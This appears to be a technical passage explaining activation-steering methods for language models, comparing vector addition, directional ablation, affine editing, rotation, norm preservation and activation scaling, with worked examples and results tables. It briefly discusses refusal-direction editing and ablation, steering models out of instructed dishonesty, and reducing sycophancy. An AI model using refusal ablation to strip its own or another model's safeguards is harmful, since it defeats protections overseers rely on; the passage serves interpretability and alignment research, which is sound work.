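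| Method and setting | Formula for h′ | From (3, 4) | From (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector, α = 1 | h + αv | (9, 4), 24°, 9.8 | (12, 8), 34°, 14.4 |
| Unit vector, α = 1 | h + αd | (4, 4), 45°, 5.7 | (7, 8), 49°, 10.6 |
| Scaled to the typical norm, α = 0.5 | h + αnd | (7, 4), 30°, 8.1 | (10, 8), 39°, 12.8 |
| Addition, then restoring the norm, α = 1 | ‖h‖ (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖ | (4.6, 2.0), 24°, 5 | (8.3, 5.5), 34°, 10 |
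| Rotation to θ = 30° | ‖h‖ (cos θ d + sin θ u) | (4.3, 2.5), 30°, 5 | (8.7, 5.0), 30°, 10 |
| Affine editing, α = 1 | h − (h·d)d + (μ₋·d)d + αv | (8, 4), 27°, 8.9 | (8, 8), 45°, 11.3 |

In the rotation formula, u is the unit vector along the part of h that is perpendicular to d, here (0, 1).

Adding the raw vector turns the short activation by 29 degrees and the long one by 19. Restoring the norm afterwards doesn't change these angles. Scaling α to the typical norm n doesn't make them equal either, because n is the same for every token at the layer. This scaling is useful for carrying a setting from one layer or model to another, since α = 0.5 always means half the typical norm. Only rotation brings both activations to the same angle, and only affine editing gives both the same component of 8 along d.

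*Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) introduced affine editing, which replaces the activation's component along d with a chosen one. The new component is the average for the negative examples when α = 0 and the average for the positive examples when α = 1. An older method, directional ablation, sets the component to zero: h′ = h − (h·d)d. In the example, it turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), although even texts that lack the concept have an average component of 2.

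Marshall and colleagues argue that zero is a poor default because typical activations lie far from it. In a recurrent language model from the RWKV family, ablating the component to zero produced nonsense, while setting it to its average over the negative examples gave readable text. On Llama 3 8B, the behaviour depended less on the prompt with affine editing than with addition. The control wasn't perfect, and coefficients slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 worked best. They note that addition may be preferable if the aim is only to bias the model, because it preserves the differences between prompts.

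Herbster and colleagues compared adding a fixed vector with setting the activation's component along that vector to a target value, on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. System prompts told the models to be dishonest or dismissive, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion. Every method restored much of the trait at its best setting, but fixed addition became much less effective after small changes to the layer or coefficient. It also lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks and led to more repeated text over conversations of five or ten turns.

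The difference can't be attributed entirely to the target, because the target method also skips tokens whose component is already above a threshold. On Llama, the component for ordinary text often lay near or below the honesty threshold, so the method edited that text as well, and capability dropped.

### Addition and ablation as rotations

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that addition and ablation are both special cases of rotation. Their derivation splits the activation into its component along d, which is h·d, and the perpendicular remainder h⊥. Adding αd changes the first and leaves the second alone, so the new angle to d is

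θ′ = arctan(‖h⊥‖ / (h·d + α))

with angles above 90 degrees when the denominator is negative. For h = (3, 4), α = 1 gives 45 degrees, α = 10 gives 17 degrees and α = 100 gives 2 degrees. Each further unit of α turns the activation less than the last, and no finite α brings the angle to exactly 0. At α = −3 the denominator is zero and the angle is 90 degrees, which is ablation. Once normalisation has fixed the length, all that remains of either edit is a turn in the plane that contains h and d.

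This equivalence is exact only for the input to the next layer, because the residual stream keeps its new length. In the table, raw addition increases the length of (3, 4) from 5 to 9.8, and restoring the norm brings it back to 5 without changing the new direction. The next layer receives the same normalised vector in both cases and adds the same output to the stream, but after raw addition alone that output is only about half as large relative to the stream. The length therefore affects how much the later layers can still change the stream.

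Angular Steering itself does not rotate in the plane of h and d, which is different for every token and may contain other strong features of the text. It uses one fixed plane. Vu and Nguyen compute a difference of means before every attention and MLP part, and take the one most similar to the others as the first axis, b₁. The second axis, b₂, is the first principal component of all these candidates, made perpendicular to b₁. The edit is

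h′ = h − P(h) + p (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

where P(h) is the projection of h onto the plane and p is the length of that projection. Everything outside the plane stays as it was. Suppose the plane consists of the first two entries and h = (3, 4, 12), which has length 13. Then p = 5, and θ = 30° gives (4.3, 2.5, 12), again of length 13.

This is a much smaller edit than turning the whole activation to 30 degrees from b₁. The angle between the activation and b₁ falls only from 77 to 71 degrees, and even θ = 0 would bring it only to 67. Vu and Nguyen swept θ around the full circle in steps of 10 degrees and measured the perplexity of the generated text under the unsteered model. On Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity averaged 2.1 with a maximum of 2.7 in the fixed plane, and averaged 4.8 with a maximum of 33.5 in the plane of h and d. This doesn't show that the fixed plane does less damage for a given amount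 of steering, because in the plane of h and d the same θ turns the entire activation, which is a larger edit.

Rotation's more dependable advantage is that it is easier to tune. When Vu and Nguyen tuned both methods in the same plane, addition and rotation changed the target behaviour about equally. Addition needed an unbounded coefficient for each layer, while rotation needed one angle between 0 and 360 degrees. Two small models, with 3 billion parameters each, still often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, and the Qwen model sometimes switched to Chinese after English prompts. Rotating only the activations that already pointed towards b₁ made the text more consistently coherent.

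*Selective Steering* claims that the formula above does not preserve the norm, but its proof shows only that setting θ = 0 can change the activation. This change is expected because θ is a target angle, and it leaves the activation's length the same.

### Separating the angle from the length

Most comparisons between addition and rotation change the activation's angle and length together. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026). They steered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic text. All methods used the same difference-of-means direction, applied to every token at a layer three quarters of the way through the model.

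Their main comparison involves Spherical Steering, which turns each activation towards d until the cosine of the angle reaches a target γ, and keeps the norm. (In the version that *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes, it turns only activations that lean sufficiently towards the opposite direction.) The matching form of addition chooses a separate coefficient for each token:

α = ‖h‖ (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

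where c is the cosine before steering. For h = (3, 4), c is 0.6. A target of 30 degrees means γ = 0.87 and requires α = 3.9, which gives (6.9, 4), with length 8. Spherical Steering gives (4.3, 2.5), with length 5. The two results point in exactly the same direction, so any difference in what the model then writes must come from the length.

They first measured how much norms vary at the steered layer. The table shows the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean for five of the models.

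| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

The large figures for all prompt tokens come mainly from the first few positions, especially the first token, whose activation is often far longer than the rest. Excluding that token from the average therefore gives a better typical norm for scaling α. In text generated by instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, norms are stable enough that a fixed α rotates activations by a fairly similar angle at each token. Gemma's norms vary more, probably because it also normalises the output of each attention and MLP block, and it needed a much wider search over α.

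Next, Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether information about a concept lies in an activation's direction or its norm. They trained linear classifiers on the full activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. For sentiment in film reviews on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the accuracies were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%, respectively. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling never changed accuracy by more than a percentage point, and classifiers trained on the norm alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. The norm's poor results are unsurprising in the Llama and Qwen models, since a norm that varies by 8% can't carry much information. Gemma is a better test because its norms vary widely, and its concept information also lay in the direction.

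### Whether to preserve the norm

These results support half of the argument for norm-preserving steering. If the concept lies in the direction, changing the length adds nothing to the intended effect. Keeping the norm also leaves the stream at a length that later layers were trained on. Some experiments also favour preserving the norm. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found that a rotation handled harmful prompts better than an additive update of matched size. But the two updates also moved the activations along different paths, so the difference in length may not explain the gap.

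The matched comparison instead favored addition. For small turns, Spherical Steering and matched addition behaved much alike. For large ones, Spherical Steering made the model's predictions on ordinary text far worse and lowered MMLU scores more, although the two were about equally effective on the target tasks. To confirm that the length was responsible, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the angle fixed and multiplied the length by factors from 0.9 to 1.2. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the change in the target measure in percentage points.

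| Target cosine γ | Perplexity, norm kept | Perplexity, norm × 1.2 | Target measure, norm kept | Target measure, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, the longer activation nearly halves the perplexity. But the perplexity is still 83.5 times normal, so the model is broken, and the target measure is lower than at γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.3, where the model still works, the length hardly matters. The experiment is good evidence against norm preservation as a general rule, but it matters little in practice to anyone who steers moderately.

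Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that rotating an activation strongly while keeping its length fixed crowds out other information. Rotating a perpendicular activation to γ = 0.7 shrinks everything unrelated to d to 71% of its former size, while adding d to reach the same direction leaves that content at full size and makes the whole vector 40% longer. After normalisation, however, both methods give the next layer the same input. The difference must arise when later layers add their outputs to the stream, because those outputs displace more of the original content when the stream is shorter.

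A second result from the same study complicates this explanation. With one fixed α for all tokens, restoring the norm after addition, which also changes only the length, barely changed perplexity or the target measure. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that a fixed α barely rotates very long activations, such as the first token's, whereas a target cosine rotates them as far as any others.

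*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) points out that bringing every token's activation to the same angle from d requires a large rotation for activations nearly perpendicular to d, even though these have little to do with the concept. It instead makes the target proportional to the token's existing alignment with d, so the strength depends on the input. The method normalises the activation, rotates it and then restores its original length.

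Plain addition is adequate for moderate steering if α is set relative to the activation norm. Rotation is worth the extra code when one setting must work across layers, or across tokens whose activations differ greatly in length. Neither method is safe at large angles, and letting the activation lengthen reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

### What happens as α grows

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived how the output changes with α in a simplified model that turns each context directly into a vector, and each vector into next-token probabilities. They assumed that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that the model has learned its training data perfectly.

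In this model, the average probability of the target concept's tokens rises along an S-shaped curve as α increases. The probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls, as it did for "fine" in the toy example with "awful" and "lovely". Tokens unrelated to the concept peak at a smaller α, so there is a range of α in which the target tokens become more likely while the model still spreads its probability over many words. The peak comes at a different α for each context, so any single coefficient is a compromise between prompts.

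The loss on ordinary text, meanwhile, grows with the square of α at first:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½Vα²

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. V measures how unevenly the steering vector favours some of the likely next tokens over others. The increase in cross-entropy has no term proportional to α because the trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. A small α therefore raises cross-entropy only slightly, though always by some amount, and doubling it roughly quadruples the increase.

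For a real transformer, they prove that as α becomes very large, the logits approach those of the normalised steering vector alone, and the prompt loses its influence. This happens because αv dominates the stream and the final normalisation removes its length. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens for a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for a "math" vector included "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

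Tests on eleven language models matched most of this. On a million tokens of web text, every model's loss was lowest at α = 0 and levelled off at large α. The concept's presence, as judged by a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, mostly followed an S-curve. The exceptions came from settings where punctuation became the most likely token and the text degenerated before the concept appeared.

### Choosing α with a sweep

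No formula gives the best α in advance, but a systematic search takes little compute. The procedure below combines the two-step strategy of Taimeskhanov and colleagues with the selection rule of Herbster and colleagues.

1. Express α in a unit that carries over between layers, such as a fraction of the typical activation norm.
2. Starting from a small value, keep doubling α until the output clearly breaks down. This sets the upper limit of the search.
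3. Choose about ten values between zero and that limit, and generate answers at each one to prompts that played no part in building the vector.
4. Score every answer twice, once for the target behaviour and once for coherence, without letting one score influence the other.
5. Plot behaviour against coherence, with one point for each α. Among the points that keep at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence, take the one with the most of the target behaviour.
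6. Read some of the answers at that setting and at the next one up.

Herbster and colleagues used the 90% threshold, but a different application may call for a stricter one. The limit can also be set on other measures, such as perplexity. In Aparin and Gaintseva's norm-preserving results, letting perplexity at most double would mean choosing γ = 0.3. That setting achieves 6.0 of the 6.7 points available at any strength, and gaining the remaining 0.7 would mean almost five times as much perplexity.

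Over-steering usually causes repeated phrases, off-topic words related to the concept, or broken grammar. The prompt affects the output less at high α, so a quick check is to give the model two unrelated prompts. If the answers begin to resemble each other, α is too high.

Automatic measures can detect much of this. *Selective Steering* uses four: perplexity, the share of repeated four-token sequences, the number of characters from the wrong script, and how much the text shrinks under a standard compression program. Perplexity should not be the only measure, because a model that repeats a single phrase is predictable and can score well. Repetition also builds up over a conversation, so a test on single answers can miss it. This happens even without steering, so any multi-turn test needs the unsteered model as a baseline.

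Increasing α past the useful range may barely strengthen the effect, or may even weaken it. *Model vs. User* (2026) steers models towards one human value and away from another. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, raising α from 4 to 5 changed the effect only from −0.33 to −0.35, while coherence fell from 28.5 to 11.6. In a Qwen model with a different pair of values, the effect shrank from −0.75 at α = 3 to −0.36 at α = 5. The study uses the smallest α that produced a statistically significant change, which it describes as a convention rather than an optimum. Both the effect and the loss of coherence depended on the steering direction, so α has to be tuned separately for each new vector.

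## Scaling activations instead of adding to them

The methods so far rely on a direction that a researcher computes in advance. Activation scaling multiplies the activations that the model has just computed for the current input. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, write it as

h′ = h(1 + βa)

where a is a learned number and β sets the overall strength and sign, as the steering coefficient does for an added vector. Each combination of layer, token position and site has its own a. A site is a point within the layer, such as the output of the attention part, the output of the MLP part, or the residual stream after both.

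With h = (3, 4) and β = 1, a = 1 strengthens the activation to (6, 8), a = −0.5 weakens it to (1.5, 2), a = −1 reduces it to (0, 0), and a = −2 reverses it to (−3, −4). Every result lies on the line through zero and h, so no value of a gives (4, 3). Likewise, scaling can't add politeness to an activation that contains nothing about it.

This restriction applies only to the activation being scaled. Suppose an MLP part outputs m and the model adds it to the stream h. After scaling m, the stream is

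h + m(1 + βa) = (h + m) + βam

Scaling the output m of one part of the model is ordinary steering with m as the steering vector, except that the model computes a new m for every input. It therefore turns the residual stream towards or away from whatever that part was already adding.

### Scaling the residual stream under layer normalisation

Scaling the residual stream itself has a less obvious effect. Suppose we multiply the stream at one token by a positive number c. The factor cancels, as it did for RMSNorm when the input doubled. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of h, LayerNorm computes

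(ch − cμ) / (cσ) = (h − μ) / σ

and the next layer receives the same input as before. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proved this invariance when they introduced the method. In practice it is only almost exact, because implementations add a tiny constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, as in the formula that Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give for GPT-2. A negative c reverses the normalised vector, which is a drastic edit.

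As with norm-preserving steering, the stream's length still affects what later layers can change. The next layer adds the same output f to a longer or shorter stream:

ch + f = c(h + f/c)

If the residual stream h is multiplied by a positive scalar c before a layer adds its output f, the result is ch + f = c(h + f/c). The next normalisation removes the outer c, so the following layer receives the same input as if f had been divided by c. For example, suppose h = (3, 4) and f = (4, −3), two perpendicular vectors of equal length. Without scaling, adding f turns the stream by 45 degrees. With c = 2 it turns the stream by 27 degrees, and with c = 0.5 by 63. A scalar above 1 therefore reduces how much later layers change the stream's direction, and a scalar below 1 increases it. After the last layer nothing more is added, so a positive scalar has almost no effect.

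*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if each of L layers writes an independent vector of length 1, the stream's length is about √L, and the next layer needs an output of about that length to overwrite it. After 25 layers, the required output length is about 5, and doubling the stream raises it to about 10. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) found that the size of layer outputs relative to the stream also matters in trained models. In a task where the scale of the input should not matter, the residual stream made the model sensitive to scale, and the model compensated by learning attention outputs larger than the stream.

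Some neurons also control the length of the residual stream vector without any steering. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write mostly in directions the unembedding barely responds to. They change the divisor in the final LayerNorm, which changes how spread out the token probabilities are but has little effect on the tokens' ranking.

### The training objective on "Rome is in"

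Stoehr and colleagues learn the scalars by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights fixed. Each training prompt comes with a correct and a wrong next token. For "Rome is in", these are "Italy" and "France". The aim is for the model to prefer "Italy" at β = +1 and "France" at β = −1. Training maximises

E + λ_F F + λ_M M

where E measures effectiveness, F faithfulness and M sparsity, and the two λs set how much the last two count. Each term is zero at best and otherwise negative.

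For this prompt, the effectiveness term is

E = −max(0, France⁺ − Italy⁺ + m) − max(0, Italy⁻ − France⁻ + m)

where Italy⁺ is the logit of "Italy" at β = +1, Italy⁻ is its logit at β = −1, and m is a margin. Suppose m = 1. If the logits at β = +1 are 9 for "Italy" and 6 for "France", "Italy" leads by more than the margin and there is no penalty. If they are 7 and 7.5 at β = −1, "France" leads by only half the margin, so E = −0.5. Without a margin, training would stop pushing as soon as the preferred token was barely ahead, which might not hold on a new prompt.

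The faithfulness term, F, keeps the rest of the prediction intact. "Rome is in" could also continue with "the" or "ruins", and steering towards a country shouldn't change how likely those are. F is minus the KL divergence between the steered and original token probabilities, summed over β = +1 and β = −1. KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) weighted by p, where p is a token's new probability and q is its old one.

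This measure also penalises the intended change. Suppose the original probabilities are 50% for "Italy", 10% for "France" and 40% for everything else. Swapping the two countries' probabilities and leaving the rest unchanged gives a KL divergence of 0.64, so F and E conflict even when the edit is perfect.

The sparsity term M is an L1 penalty, equal to the negative of the sum of the scalars' absolute values. It pushes small scalars towards zero as strongly as large ones, so scalars that contribute little end up at or near zero. Ideally, only a few scalars stay clearly nonzero for "Rome is in", perhaps at "Rome" in some middle layers and at the final "in", which would indicate where the model determines the country.

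### How many numbers each method learns

GPT2-XL has 48 layers, and each activation has 1,600 entries. For a 19-token prompt and one site per layer, scaling needs 48 × 19 = 912 numbers, one for each layer and token. Learning a separate steering vector at each of the same places needs 912 × 1,600 = 1,459,200 numbers.

However, the second figure describes an unusually large form of vector steering. Contrastive Activation Addition adds the same vector at one layer to every token of the answer. In GPT2-XL that vector would be 1,600 numbers, so 912 scalars is only modestly fewer. The scalars are also tied to fixed token positions, so they only work on prompts of the same length, whereas a single vector works on prompts of any length.

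### Two tasks and their trade-offs

The experiments use two synthetic tasks with single-token answers. In the country–capital task, the prompt contains a false statement, such as that the capital of Germany is Paris, followed by a question about that country's capital. The model can answer "Berlin", which it learned in training, or "Paris", which is in the prompt. The other task, indirect object identification, uses sentences like "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to", where the correct next word is "Anne".

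Stoehr and colleagues trained scalars and vectors on the attention and MLP outputs of GPT-2 Small, at all layers and positions, trying values of 0, 1, 10 and 100 for the margin and both λs. They plotted the Pareto frontier, which contains the results that no other result beats on both of the measures being compared. On the frontier for effectiveness and faithfulness, about half the points came from scalars and half from vectors. Vectors did better on the training prompts, but their performance dropped more on the test prompts, probably because they have many more parameters and so overfit more.

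On the frontier for the trade-off between effectiveness and sparsity, about 85% of the points came from scaling. This is partly because the sparsity measure counts every learned number of at least 0.01 in absolute value. Editing one place with a scalar adds at most one to the count, while editing it with a vector in GPT-2 Small can add up to 768. Counting edited places instead would have been a fairer test of whether scaling needs fewer interventions.

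Based on these plots, the paper describes scaling as comparable to steering vectors in effectiveness and faithfulness. The paper's generalisation test is less favourable to scaling. The table gives the effectiveness score, with the margin set to zero, for interventions trained on the country–capital task. A score of 0 means the intervention always produces the intended preference in both directions.

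| Method | Training prompts | Test prompts | Same task, different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation scaling | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Dynamic scaling | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

The scores are in logits, so if a shortfall of 1.57 came entirely from one direction of steering, the token that should have ended up less likely would still be 4.8 times as likely as the other. With a shortfall of 0.12, it would be 1.13 times as likely. Overfitting can't explain the gap, because plain scaling was far behind even on its training prompts.

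The two results are compatible. The frontier shows each method's best results across many settings, while the table compares all methods at a single shared setting, which may have suited scaling badly. When training on a single prompt, for instance, Stoehr and colleagues typically gave scalars ten times the learning rate of vectors. Scaling can therefore compete with vectors on these tasks after a search over settings, but the evidence doesn't show that it is an equally effective replacement.

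None of the methods worked well on the different wording. Without an intervention, the model's preference is the same in both directions, so one of the two conditions fails by the full gap between the logits. The table doesn't include the score for this baseline, so a score like −2.10 could mean partial success or none.

### Reading the scalars as a map

Stoehr and colleagues also wanted to use the scalars to identify which parts of the model matter for a task. In GPT2-XL, on an indirect object prompt with the answer "Tom", the trained scalars increased the residual stream at "Tom" around layers 15 to 20 and decreased it at "Anne". By the derivation above, this scaling changes how easily later layers can overwrite the residual stream, but the next layer still receives the same normalised vector. The increase at "Tom" therefore does not mean that the next layer receives more information about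 Tom, although that is the natural reading.

Learned steering vectors are harder to interpret than scalars. When the researchers fitted vectors five times on the same prompt, the directions differed each time, although the pattern of lengths was more stable. This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that many vectors have nearly the same effect. The map of scalars is simpler because a scalar has no direction to vary.

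Scores from other interpretability methods can also serve as scalars. Activation patching measures how much the output changes when a researcher replaces an activation with one from another prompt. Using its scores in the scaling formula flipped the answer on a country–capital prompt and on a second prompt about a different country. Scores from direct logit attribution, which measures how well the output of each part of the model aligns with the unembedding vectors of the answers, did not flip the answer.

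### Letting the scalar depend on the activation

Dynamic scaling removes the dependence on token position. It computes each scalar from the activation:

a = g · h / ‖h‖

where g is a learned vector for each layer and site, shared by all positions. The scalar is large when h points along g and negative when it points the other way, so g acts as a detector for activations worth strengthening or weakening. With g = (2, 0) and β = 1, the activation (3, 4) has a = 1.2 and grows by a factor of 2.2. The activation (0, 5) has a = 0 and stays as it is. Gates, which decide whether to steer at all, use the current activation in a similar way.

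For one site in GPT2-XL, this takes 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 numbers. For a 19-token prompt, that is 84 times as many as plain scaling needs, but a nineteenth as many as separate vectors need. On test prompts it scored −0.30, close to the vectors' −0.12 and far better than plain scaling's −1.57. It also works on prompts of different lengths, and one version trained on a mix of tasks did comparatively well on each of them. This method can't add a new direction either, because the edited activation stays on its original line, so most of plain scaling's deficit in this test must come from using the same factors for every prompt.

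All of these results come from small models, the largest being GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia (1.4 billion). Stoehr and colleagues also did not test free text, where a change in tone or honesty over several paragraphs is much harder to score than a choice between two single-token answers. They acknowledge that the method has many settings to tune, including the margin, the two λs and the amount of noise in the initial scalars.

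### Scaling individual dimensions

Later work on larger models scaled individual entries of an activation by separate factors. Doubling only the first entry of (3, 4) gives (6, 4), which points in a different direction. This is more flexible than scaling the whole activation, but it still can't change an entry that is zero. *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced SADI, which selects entries that differ between positive and negative examples and scales them according to the current input. Choosing the entries at random lowered accuracy on a story-completion task from 79.75% to 71.87%.

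Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, took this further with AUSteer, which edits at most 100 entries in the whole model. It ranks them using contrast pairs, such as a question with a right answer and the same question with a wrong one. For each entry, it counts how often the value is higher in the positive text. The entries with the most lopsided counts receive the edit

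x′ = x(1 + γ)

where γ is an overall strength α times the share of pairs in which the entry was higher. If the entry was usually lower, γ is minus α times that share. With α = 15 and a share of 90%, γ is 13.5 and the entry becomes 14.5 times as large. These are not gentle adjustments. The best values of α in the main experiments ranged from 8 to 100.

Feng and colleagues state that the edit preserves each entry's sign, but at these strengths that is true only for positive γ. An entry that was lower in 90% of pairs has γ = −13.5, so the edit multiplies it by −12.5, which reverses its sign and makes it larger in magnitude. The rule also doesn't account for the entry's original sign. If an entry is typically −1 in positive texts and −2 in negative ones, it counts as higher in positive texts, and scaling moves a value of −1 to −14.5, far from both typical values.

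*CANS* (2026) avoids this second problem by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the target behaviour, which gives the effect, with the correct sign, of slightly scaling that neuron. It also estimates how much the model's general capability would change from scaling each neuron.

AUSteer works well despite these flaws. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of reasoning and maths questions.

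| Model | Unsteered | Contrastive Activation Addition | SADI | AUSteer on attention heads | AUSteer on MLP parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2% | 81.1% | 82.1% | 82.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.6% | 80.6% | 80.8% | 83.2% | 81.5% |

Tuning the settings on only 100 validation examples gave 61.0% on Llama 2, so the advantage doesn't depend on an exhaustive search. AUSteer also improved free-text answers to prompts from a dataset of human preferences. Applied to the MLP parts, it raised Llama 2's win rate over its unsteered answers by 22 points, compared with 13.5 for SADI. GPT-5-mini judged the answers.

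AUSteer also improved the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, compressed to 4 bits per weight, but by less. Accuracy rose from 89.5% to 90.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 78.1% to 80.0% on pronoun resolution. On COPA, a set of 500 cause-and-effect questions, it rose from 98.6% to 99.2%, a difference of three questions. Feng and colleagues compared AUSteer only with the unsteered model at this size, so the results don't show whether scaling still beats adding vectors.

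The benefit of scaling disappears quickly as more entries are scaled. On COPA, Llama 2 scored 70.8% unsteered and 82.8% with fewer than 100 scaled entries, but its score fell to 77.2% with 200 entries, 73.2% with 500 and 70.8% with 1,000. Feng and colleagues explain this by showing that different entries favour different output tokens, so scaling many of them mixes helpful changes with harmful ones.

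They also report that scaling a single entry of one attention head raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 74.5%, above the 73.7% that SADI reached by editing the whole head. That comparison is weaker because they chose the best of about 32 entries, which would produce some advantage by chance.

### Scaling a subspace

Scaling can also apply to a group of directions. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses PCA to find a subspace of 100 or 150 dimensions from pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The method multiplies the activation's component in that subspace by β² and the rest by β. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, increasing β generally led to more honesty and less sycophancy. The rank correlation between β and honesty averaged +0.92, compared with −0.12 for Contrastive Activation Addition.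 A correlation of +1 would mean that every increase in β raised honesty.

It is unclear why this works, and Chen and colleagues describe the effect without claiming a mechanism. Before PCA, the method subtracts the average difference between sycophantic and honest activations, which is the direction that Contrastive Activation Addition uses. Scaling also enlarges a component whichever way it points, so it doesn't necessarily push activations towards honesty.

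One comparison happens to test the role of the activation's length. Apart from a constant offset, multiplying the two components by β² and β gives the same direction as multiplying them by β^1.5 and β^0.5, but a different length. The next layer's normalised input is therefore nearly the same. Yet with the second pair of multipliers, the correlation fell from +0.92 to +0.48, and the largest gain in honesty fell from 13.5 to 7.3 points. This suggests that part of the effect comes from reducing the influence of later layers, though with only six values of β per test, some of the difference may be noise.

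### Scaling compared with adding

Direct comparisons of scaling and addition have given conflicting results. In AUSteer, replacing the scaling with a fixed addition at the selected entries lowered Gemma's average accuracy from 84.0% to 82.1%. But Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, trained both kinds of edit on the outputs of attention heads, using 200 examples per task, and found that added offsets consistently improved performance more than scaling did. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) also reports that scaling was less effective than addition for controlling several values at once.

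Scaling may do worse than adding an offset because it has little effect on entries near zero, whereas an offset can change any entry. This seems likelier than Lai and colleagues' explanation that scaling changes activations uniformly, since their version has a separate factor for each entry. Their full method learns both scaling and offsets, with separate switches that can turn off either one for each head. It outperformed versions that used one switch for both.

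Scaling is most promising when the model already computes the desired answer but another signal outweighs it, as with "Berlin" and "Paris" in the country–capital task. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for example, strengthens neurons specific to the input's language and slightly weakens the more numerous neurons that languages share. When the activation contains little of the desired behaviour, adding a vector is the better choice because scaling has little to amplify.

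## Training the vector on preferences

Researchers can also learn a steering vector by gradient descent, as Stoehr and colleagues learned their scalars. This requires a training set, a loss to minimise and a search over learning rates. Papers often describe steering as control without retraining, which for a learned vector means only that the model's weights stay frozen. The optimiser changes just the entries of v, roughly two thousand numbers in a 2-billion-parameter model.

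If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited activation h + αv at one token, then the gradient with respect to v is αg, summed over the edited tokens. Training therefore optimizes v for its effect on the model's output, whereas a difference of means is computed only from two groups of activations. Deciding what to reward in the output is harder, and researchers have tried several losses.

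### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering methods on many concepts. It has four sets of 500 concepts, one for each of layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter version. A typical concept is "terms related to online gambling and casinos". The concepts are machine-written labels for the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few directions from a dictionary of thousands.

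Each concept has 144 synthetic training examples. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini answers an instruction and works the concept into the answer. In the other half, the model to be steered gives ordinary answers to other instructions.

To test a method, the benchmark draws ten everyday instructions for each concept and generates answers of up to 128 tokens at 14 strengths. A judge model rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The AxBench steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

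score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The harmonic mean of ratings of 2, 2 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, slightly below their ordinary average of 1.67. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 have an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores 0, as does a string of casino words that ignores the question. An average score of 0.75 could mean that half the answers scored 1.5 and the other half 0.

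The strength is chosen separately for each concept, using five of the ten instructions, and the reported score comes from the other five. This prevents a lucky choice of strength from inflating the result.

The table shows the original steering scores. The last column shows how well each method detects the concept in a text, as the average probability that it gives a text with the concept a higher reading than one without it.

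| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
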